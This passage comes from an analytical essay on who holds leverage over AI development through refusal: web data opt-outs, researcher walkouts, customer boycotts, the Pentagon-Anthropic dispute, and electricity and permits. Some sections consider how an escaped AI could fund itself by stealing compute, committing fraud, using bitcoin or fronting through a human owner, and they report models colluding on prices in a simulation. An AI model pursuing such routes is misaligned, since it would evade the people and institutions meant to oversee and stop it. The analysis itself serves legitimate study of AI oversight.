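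Most of the sites in Piperic's count used a ready-made list of banned crawlers. On 71 per cent of them, the list was identical to the one that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, inserts when an owner turns on a single setting. The list also bans the crawler of Baidu, China's largest search engine, so some owners may be refusing more than they realise. One small site's text is worth almost nothing to OpenAI, and its owner would gain little by organising other sites to refuse. The setting partly solves this problem by letting many owners block the same crawlers without having to organise.

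Cloudflare tested this combined leverage in 2026. Some crawlers collect pages for both a search engine and AI training, so a site could not refuse one use without losing the other. In July, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September Cloudflare would block such crawlers, including those of Google, Apple and Microsoft, on any site whose owner had refused training. Those companies' search engines could have lost many pages.

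On the day, Cloudflare let the three companies' crawlers through. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" label, which all three received. To earn it, a crawler operator must let sites opt out of training and of AI-written search summaries, show them how it uses each page, and confirm publicly that opting out of training won't lower their search ranking. An operator can also qualify by promising to do this by a set date. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs, while Microsoft's support for them through robots.txt was still to come.

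The threat probably achieved something, but it is hard to say how much, because Google already had a control for refusing training and the account of the companies' concessions comes from Cloudflare, which sells the service. The episode also shows how much millions of sites depend on one intermediary. In July 2025, Cloudflare (2025) said it would block AI crawlers by default, but the settings it recommended to new customers in September 2026 allow AI training on any site without advertisements.

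Websites also need some of the companies they might refuse. Cloudflare says 17 per cent of site owners restrict AI training but fewer than 1 per cent block search crawlers, because search engines send them readers. Publishers who want to keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries may have to leave ordinary search results too, which could ruin them. They lose far less by refusing a company that sends them almost no readers. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that in July 2025 Anthropic's crawlers fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent back. Even so, *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites evidence that blocking AI crawlers reduces large publishers' traffic.

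Many publishers would also supply data to AI companies at the right price. Some news sites block every popular AI crawler except the one whose owner has bought a licence, so a company that can pay will probably get their data.

Crawlers can ignore robots.txt. Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace* reports that Reach, a British newspaper group, counted more than 100 million successful scrapes of its content in six months. An executive at People Inc., an American publisher, described crawlers that return under false names after being blocked, then pose as human readers, and finally connect through private homes' internet connections. The article doesn't establish how much of this text ends up in training, but it shows that crawlers can take a lot of content even from a determined, well-funded publisher that refuses them access.

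### What the blocking has cost AI models

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues measured what AI developers lose by respecting these refusals. They trained one model on a large public collection of educational web text, and another on the same collection without documents from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which made it 8 per cent smaller. For a third model, they also removed text from 1,158 news publishers, to see what would happen if the whole news industry refused. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

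| Training text | Average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|
| Full collection | 42.5 |
| Without sites that had opted out | 42.8 |
| Without those sites or any of the news publishers | 42.6 |

The differences are too small to be meaningful. One reason is that other sites republish the same material, so a newspaper can withhold its own pages but not the copies or the facts in them. Fan and colleagues found long passages shared with the New York Times in 0.354 per cent of documents in the full collection, and still in 0.267 per cent after removing the sites that had opted out.

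Medicine was an exception. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from sites that allowed it, then continued training it with or without medical pages from sites that had opted out. The medical pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on questions about public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. The gain was much less clear in a model trained on 100 billion tokens, so losing specialist text might do more harm as models improve. Models trained without the opted-out sites were also worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting false claims written to mislead them.

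These models were tiny by the standards of 2026, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for larger ones. More sites have also refused since January 2025. But if losing every newspaper barely affects a model, an individual newspaper has very little leverage by withholding its text. A few medical publishers might have more if they refused together, which fits Vincent and colleagues' suggestion that strikers should target particular kinds of data.

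### Why a trained model keeps what it learned

Training gradually adjusts a model's parameters to improve its predictions. When training ends, the company can delete the text, because the model runs on the parameters alone. Blocking a crawler today therefore doesn't affect existing models, and it doesn't remove old copies of a site's pages. Fan and colleagues used a collection drawn from a web archive that goes back to 2008 and followed a site's crawling preferences only as they stood on the day it visited.

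Deleting the data from a company's files doesn't help unless the company also retrains or deletes the model. Vincent and colleagues use the term "data laundering" for keeping a model trained on data that people have withdrawn. Governments can prevent this. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made one company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

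A trained model could run forever without more data, but it would gradually fall out of date, so companies let it look things up on the web as it works. Sites that block these lookups affect a model already in use, because it can't report this morning's news without access to a site that carries it. Blocking a chatbot's live visits therefore acts much faster than refusing to let its maker train on the same articles, though any other site with the same news can undo the effect.

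### Data that models write themselves

If people stop supplying text, a company can have a model write more. The company gives the model a web page, asks for a clearer version or exercises based on it, discards the poor results and trains the next model on the rest.

Training models carelessly on AI-generated text makes them worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

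When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one in 1,000 documents mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly generates 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, the successor would learn nothing about it, and neither would any later model trained only on the successor's output. Common material survives, but each generation adds its own mistakes.

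The decline depends on throwing the human text away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the damage was minor. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new data to what was already there. They derived the result exactly for a simple statistical model, linear regression. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n times the error after one. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total and adds only 1/n² to the error, so the error after n generations is at most

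1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original. After ten generations, that is about 1.5 instead of 10, and it never exceeds 1.65 however long the process continues. Their experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

Some model-written text is useful for training. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of data. With a large enough data budget, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same accuracy at predicting text as models trained only on ordinary pages, and did so five to ten times as fast. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary ones, and textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch gave worse results on many subjects. The best results came from a mixture that was mostly human text, and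 even the rephrased part was based on pages that people had written.

Companies that want to keep human text in their training data may find it harder to recognise. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) warned that AI-written pages were spreading rapidly across the web and could degrade future models. Archives from before 2022 avoid the problem, but companies already have those. People who can supply new text and prove that a person wrote it may therefore have some leverage.

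### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning is another way around the shortage of good text. A company gives a model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks each one, and training adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, and the model can find methods that no person showed it.

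DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero in this way without any human-written solutions. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, according to the company's January 2025 paper on the R1 models. People had still written the problems, a step that *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removed. One model invented small programming tasks and practised on them, and a computer ran the code to establish the right answers. A version with seven billion parameters gained about 15 percentage points on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on code.

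Both experiments began with models that had already learned from human text. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning. The versions without reinforcement learning solved as many problems as the versions with it, or more. This suggests that the method mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do. But *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained for much longer solved some problems on which the original model had failed every time. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore be due more to short training runs than to reinforcement learning itself.

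Which side is right makes little difference to anyone on a data strike, because companies already have the text these models start from, and withholding new text doesn't remove it.

### Human data that is still hard to replace

A program can check whether code passes a test, but not whether a treatment plan is wise or a legal brief would persuade a judge. Companies still pay experts for such judgements. A model can imitate the experts' past judgements, but someone has to check its accuracy from time to time, particularly when the work is harder than any the experts have assessed before.

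Companies also can't generate facts about the world that nobody has recorded, such as this week's events, patients' responses to a new drug and the results of experiments. Hospitals and laboratories hold much of this information privately, which makes it easier to withhold than a web page. People's preferences are another example, since a company needs customers to try a new version of its chatbot to learn whether they prefer it.

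The people and institutions that hold this data vary greatly in leverage. A large hospital network with unique records might bargain well, but most experts who grade answers have many possible replacements, and a user who withholds her ratings is one among hundreds of millions. The data also matters more for some abilities than for others. A refusal by doctors might hold back an AI's medical work for years without slowing its programming, which it needs to help build its successor.

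### When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

The clearest case so far of a threat to withdraw research work succeeding against an AI company came at OpenAI in 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. On Monday, employees sent the board a letter demanding that the directors resign and that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, return. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs for all of them. About 500 people had signed when the letter became public. Later counts ranged from just over 700 to about 745 of roughly 770 employees (91 to 97 per cent). By late Tuesday, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back.

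OpenAI's staff were in an almost ideal position to use refusal as leverage. Each could leave for a well-paid job doing much the same work, and the company would have been nearly worthless without them. They could act together easily because they could see the number of signatures rise. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there.

The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023 didn't win everything, because one of the old directors, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board. Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return. Many employees had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis threatened the sale. Staff who threatened to leave over safety might have to act against their own financial interests, so the same unity would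 be much harder to achieve. The 2023 threat helped defeat a board that was trying to hold the chief executive in check.

No comparable threat has followed. The AI workers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 spoke out but didn't say they would stop work.

### How much research AI does in 2026

AI did little of OpenAI's research in 2023. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude's share of the code the company merges rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 per cent by May 2026. That September, an Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

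OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Both companies measured themselves, and both benefit if investors and customers think their models are good. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. The share of code Claude writes also doesn't measure its share of the research. If writing code once took 30 per cent of a researcher's time, and Claude now does 80 per cent of it instantly and without errors, she saves 24 per cent of her time. She then works about a third faster, not five times as fast.

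*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that a person had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In a test outside the AI companies, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both resulting studies. This is a useful warning, but two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

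If AI had doubled the pace of research for long, models should have started to improve faster. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, only slightly above the trend of 14 since September 2024. Both findings could be right if progress is getting harder, so that companies need AI's help to keep up the old pace, or if the acceleration is too recent or too confined to one company to show in the index.

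### What a walkout would cost a laboratory now

Suppose that 950 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers leave. AI has not made this much less serious than it would have been in 2023. The 50 who stay can each direct a team of agents, but so can researchers at rival companies. If agents make everyone four times as productive, the laboratory still falls to about a twentieth of its previous output, while its rivals continue at full speed and can hire the people who left. With those rivals only a few months behind, it could lose its place within a year.

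This overstates the damage if chips limit research more than people do. The 50 would have all the laboratory's chips to themselves and would drop the least promising experiments first, so they might still produce well over a twentieth of the output. Better agents would strengthen this effect by letting fewer people keep all the chips busy. The company could also try to hire replacements, though they would need time to learn its systems. It would still earn money from models it had already trained, provided that the engineers who run them stayed. As with training data, the refusal would mostly affect the next model.

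If researchers walked out of every laboratory at once, no laboratory could overtake the others, and progress would depend on what AI could do by itself. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent overestimates this, because people supervised the work that Claude led and chose what it should work on. A walkout now would probably stop most research of any ambition. Researchers as a group therefore still have a great deal of leverage, if they could agree to use it.

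Researchers' leverage may fade before AI can replace them, because a company that expects to automate its research by 2028 has less reason to make lasting concessions to researchers in 2027. It might still raise their pay, which costs little if it needs them for only another year. Researchers who want a lasting concession, such as outside evaluators with a legal right to stay, would do better to demand it while the company still expects to need researchers.

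## Customers and money

AI companies buy chips, electricity and researchers' time with money from customers and investors, so customers have only indirect leverage over an AI system. When a customer cancels a subscription, the system keeps running and its owner has slightly less to spend on inputs. In the short run the cancellation may even help the owner, because the chips used to serve that customer become available for research.

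Suppose a company has $4 billion in monthly revenue, spends $6 billion a month and has $24 billion in the bank. It can carry on for 12 months. If a boycott removes a tenth of its revenue, it can carry on for ten. If investors then put in another $24 billion, it can carry on for 20, which more than makes up for the lost customers. Investors do this because they expect the company to earn much more later. A boycott therefore does the most damage if it convinces them that the customers won't come back, since the company could then lose the $24 billion as well as the sales.

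An AI system inside a company depends on the company to keep paying for its computing, and customers can pressure the company. An AI that had escaped from its developer would have to buy or steal computing itself, and a boycott of the developer wouldn't affect it.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

In early February 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Financial News' *ChatGPT boycott spreads in the U.S* (2026) reports that the campaign grew after news that OpenAI executives had given large sums to a political fund backing President Trump, and that US immigration officers were using tools built on ChatGPT. It grew much faster after OpenAI agreed at the end of the month to supply the Pentagon, just as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic over limits on military use.

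The organisers claimed 700,000 supporters in February, 1.5 million by 2 March and more than 2.5 million soon afterwards. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* notes that nobody had independently verified the first figure. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the last figure includes people who had only pledged to leave or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, they would have been less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

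Their money mattered little too. If all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, about 3 per cent of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The true loss was probably far smaller. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* assumed that 10 million people left, with one paying subscriber for every 20 free users, and put the loss at about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4 per cent of the $30 billion OpenAI hoped to earn in 2026. Free users who leave may save the company money, though investors might worry about a shrinking audience.

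OpenAI's annualised revenue was just over $20 billion before the boycott. By August it had passed $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Sales might have grown faster without the boycott, but they didn't collapse.

It is harder to tell whether the boycott influenced OpenAI's conduct. The campaign had at least three grievances, and OpenAI couldn't know from a cancelled subscription which one had made the customer leave. The company was also under pressure from its own staff, many of whom had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said its Pentagon agreement already protected its red lines, through the company's control over its safety systems and the involvement of its security-cleared staff. So any safeguard in the agreement might be due more to employees, or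 to the company's earlier plans, than to customers.

Many of the people who left ChatGPT switched to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* (Bhargava, 2026) treats this as a sign of success. The switch showed OpenAI that its customers had an alternative. But leaving was easy because another company sold nearly the same product, and the customers' money still supported AI development at that company.

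### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to allow some uses of Claude, and the Pentagon then withheld its business. The company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. By that September, the Pentagon wanted Claude available for all lawful uses. Amodei would not give up the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic's later court petition claims that the company agreed to drop every other restriction, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

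On 27 February 2026, President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials had traditionally used against foreign adversaries. When the label took formal effect in March, it barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The Pentagon could therefore make other companies withdraw their money as well as withdrawing its own, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

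The Pentagon depended on Anthropic as well. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that until shortly before the break, Claude was the only AI system that could run on the Pentagon's classified cloud. Hegseth allowed six months to move the work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). That gives a rough idea of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude. OpenAI had an agreement with the Pentagon by the next day.

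Much of the argument was about the leverage an AI supplier has over its customers. Hegseth objected to soldiers being "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech." An appeals court accepted a version of this worry in September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work.

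Anthropic has said that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The figure is Anthropic's own, and a large loss helps its case in court. But a loss many times the size of the contract is plausible because the ban also applied to contractors.

The company's revenue still rose steeply. Clubic reported in May that, according to Amodei, revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, when the break came. That rate would roughly triple them in three months. Reuters (August 2026) reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that annualised revenue was above $65 billion by the end of July. The $200 million contract would have been about 0.3 per cent of that.

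Anthropic kept its two bans and went to court. In August, a judge in California struck down a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law, finding that it violated the company's right to free speech. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the full court would probably grant it. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon won concessions during the negotiations but gained no more by leaving them.

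Both boycotts took place while demand for AI was growing so fast that new customers more than replaced the ones who left. Customers would have more leverage over a company whose sales had stalled, particularly one that had borrowed heavily to build data centres. Even then, they would need to stop buying AI altogether, rather than switch companies, to slow the whole industry. In 2026, some of OpenAI's customers switched to Anthropic, and the Pentagon switched from Anthropic to OpenAI.

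### Businesses run by AI

If an AI system could earn enough money to cover its own running costs, it would not need its developer to have customers. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, have been trying out Claude as a shopkeeper since 2025. In the first phase, a version of Claude named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom and lost money. Anthropic reports that someone offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and it only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

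In phase two, Claudius ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for each item and had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks then largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped much less. The second AI was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

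People still stocked the shelves and delivered the goods. They also approved every purchase, because Anthropic hadn't given Claudius a way to pay suppliers. When the two AIs were about to fix a price for onions months in advance, an employee had to tell them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. A similar test in a newspaper's offices went much worse. Futurism reports that the AI started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

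Simulations make it easier to compare models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. A model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000.

In August 2026, Andon Labs published results from a version in which three models competed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182. This average can't be compared directly with the human estimate, since competition between machines may push down prices. The models tried to prevent this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proposed a minimum price to its rivals, soon sold below it.

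Real shops have been harder for AI agents to run. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent named Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set prices and managed three employees. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, whereas etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the budget was left after five. One of these figures may result from confusing the money lost with the money remaining.

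On either account, Luna was far from making a profit. By etailment's figures, the shop took in about $20,000, and the AI alone cost about as much. Five months' rent at $7,500 would have added $37,500, before wages and stock. Luna's pricing didn't help, since it asked $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff thought they would explode. According to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

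These experiments are good evidence that the agents couldn't yet run a physical shop profitably without help, but weaker evidence that an AI couldn't support itself. Luna's AI bill was about $4,000 a month, which many programmers earn in a week or two, and models are much better at programming than at running cafés. An AI that needed money would probably sell work online, where it wouldn't need premises, staff or supplies. It might also commit fraud, which none of these experiments would have allowed.

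### Bank accounts, payments and courts

The AI Luna could spend money because Andon Labs had funded an account and given Luna a card. The company's founders signed the shop's lease. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs also owned the shop and formally employed its workers. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna made many of the shop's decisions, but it couldn't have rented the building or hired anyone without a legal owner.

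Technology companies are making it easier for software agents to pay for things. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, links each purchase to a digitally signed record of what a person has authorised the agent to buy, which the seller and the payment company can check. Coinbase's x402, also from 2025, lets a program pay for web services in stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to stay worth a dollar. A program can create a stablecoin wallet without a bank's permission, but the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze the coins.

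An agent could avoid that risk by using a currency such as bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it. However, most sellers of chips and electricity want ordinary money, and agents usually need an exchange or a human partner to get it. An AI system also can't sue in its own name if a seller takes its money and delivers nothing. It would have to find a person or company to sue for it, or buy only from sellers it had reason to trust.

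Banks and payment companies have some leverage over an AI trying to support itself. A single bank that refuses it an account has very little, because the AI can try thousands of others. Governments can make banks refuse together, as they do with financial sanctions, but the banks have to know whom to refuse. An AI that paid someone to open a company on its behalf could look like any other customer. It would then depend on that person, who could steal the money.

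Money would matter much less to a self-sufficient AI, which would no longer have to buy anything from people. But money could help an AI become self-sufficient, since the AI could pay people to build what it couldn't yet build itself.

### Who the economy produces for

Customers as a group could also lose leverage over AI even if each of them kept her right to leave. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy serves people largely because it needs them as workers and buyers, and that AI could end both needs. Their argument runs as follows:

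1. Firms mostly produce what households will pay for. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy.
2. Households get most of their money by working. Labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.
3. AI could take over nearly all of this work, including the new tasks that people might otherwise move into. Firms that kept people on would lose out to cheaper rivals, and people would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear.
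4. Households would then receive a much smaller share of income, unless governments redistributed it or people earned enough from what they owned.
5. AI systems and the firms that use them would control more of the spending, so more of the economy would produce what they wanted, such as computing infrastructure.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households buy 70 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000 units. Households buy 100, and firms buy the other 900 as data centres, robots and power plants. Households consume more than before, but their share of demand has fallen from 70 per cent to 10 per cent. If they all halved their spending in protest, firms would lose 5 per cent of their sales, compared with 35 per cent before AI.

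Kulveit and his co-authors call it relative disempowerment when people have less influence, even though they may be richer. They also describe a worse outcome in which AI firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become hard to afford.

Economists can reply that the fifth step overlooks who owns the firms. If wages fall to a tenth of income, the other nine-tenths goes to shareholders, landlords and governments, and through them to people who want to spend it. A firm builds a data centre to sell something later and pay its owners. On this view, people remain the final buyers, however many machines trade with one another along the way. Restrepo makes the same point about land and energy.

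The reply is right that falling wages needn't make people poor, and *Gradual Disempowerment* allows that people might gain from owning capital. But household demand still might not stay large, because owners who expect high returns may reinvest nearly everything for decades. If they spent only 10% of their income, firms would sell mostly to other firms, even though people owned all of them.

Ownership would also give leverage to different people. Someone who lives on wages today can stop working or stop buying. Without wages, she could withhold very little unless she owned shares or received public money, and the government could attach conditions to that money. A large shareholder could still sell shares, vote against the directors or refuse to invest more. If a few families owned most of the AI industry, they might keep their influence over it long after most customers had lost theirs.

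Shareholders also need courts and officials to enforce their rights. Kulveit and his co-authors raise the possibility that some AI systems could effectively own themselves, so their profits would not have to go to any person. The law doesn't currently let an AI system own property, so this would require a change in the law or people willing to be owners in name only. Shareholders could also lose control more gradually, by leaving so many decisions to AI that they could no longer tell whether a firm was being run for their benefit.

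## Electricity and chips

AI companies spend much of their money on electricity and chips. Cutting off power can stop a data centre within minutes or days, but refusing to supply new chips may take years to reduce what it can do.

### How long a data centre can run without the grid

A large data centre takes high-voltage power from the grid through its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage. If the grid fails, batteries take over at once. They usually last five to fifteen minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. The generators can then run until the fuel on site runs out, after which they need deliveries. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires enough fuel on site for 12 hours, and many operators keep enough for a day or two.

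Fuel deliveries become difficult at the scale of AI data centres. Large diesel generators burn about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt data centre would need roughly 650,000 litres a day, or 19 tanker loads. A one-gigawatt site would need 190 loads a day. Fuel companies and their drivers could also refuse to make the deliveries.

Some AI sites have much less backup than this. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had left out on-site generators and backup batteries for the AI chips at its new Atlanta data centre because the local grid was so reliable. That is a sensible choice if the only risk is an accidental outage, since a training run can restart from its last saved copy. But the chips would stop as soon as the utility cut their power.

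Utilities can't simply cut off a customer they disapprove of. Whitney, who works for a government relations firm, says every data centre is in the territory of a utility that is obliged to serve it. A utility that objected to what an AI was doing would probably need a regulator or a court to release it from that duty. It would also have to protect its other customers from the effects of a sudden drop in demand. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at almost the same time, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The grid suddenly had 1,500 megawatts more than it needed, and its operators had to reduce generation to bring the voltage down.

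### The Texas pause

Governments have more freedom to refuse. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to join the state's main grid, and said none could go ahead until the audit was finished. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) puts the waiting requests at more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand, and says about 90 per cent of them come from data centres. Abbott was worried about blackouts, water and household bills rather than about what AI might do.

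ERCOT, which runs the grid, responded the same day. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT stopped approving power for new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, and suspended its first group study of large power users. Data centres that already had power kept it. Many of the projects in the queue were unlikely to go ahead. When ERCOT sorted them in September, it put only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from the study.

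The August order didn't affect data centres that planned to generate all their own electricity. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) adds that the order might also not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's territory. Whitney called it a moratorium on grid connections rather than on data centres, and expected it to push developers off the grid. She warned that many developers would ask for a connection later, when their sites were already running, leaving utilities no time to plan for them.

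In September, Abbott extended the refusal to data centres with their own power. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) reports that he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for any data centre project, including those that would never join the grid. A gas plant needs an air permit, so developers who didn't yet have a permit could no longer avoid the delay by building their own plant.

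The commission had trouble carrying out the order. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. The commission said it was complying, according to *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026). But it also shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit paper forms for staff to review, which suggests that software had been letting some permits through. An order to refuse may therefore fail if nobody changes the systems that normally grant approval.

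The permit pause lasted only eight weeks. HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) recounts that Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the state passed new laws. Ten days later, his office told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities, and permits resumed. Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* counted 2.9 gigawatts of new on-site gas plants approved within days, and forecast another 6 to 10 gigawatts before Hinojosa took office in January. ERCOT had still given no public sign by late November that it had lifted the grid pause, so Texas was again refusing data centres a grid connection while letting them build their own power plants.

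Many developers already had a reason to leave the grid before the August order, so it is hard to say how many left because of it. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid* that long waits for a connection had led developers to announce about 82 gigawatts of on-site power between the start of 2025 and mid-2026. The pause gave them another reason. A refusal that leaves an obvious alternative open is likely to make its target more independent, particularly if the target can't tell how long the refusal will last. Texas was able to close the alternative because the state also issues the permits that gas plants need.

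### Data centres with their own power plants

By mid-2026, developers of 59 American data centres planned to build about 90 gigawatts of their own power, according to Thomas, who runs the research firm Cleanview. Only about 2 gigawatts were operating, at four projects, and three-quarters of that was at the two Colossus sites Elon Musk's xAI built near Memphis. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives similar worldwide figures for March: 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power running and 114 planned.

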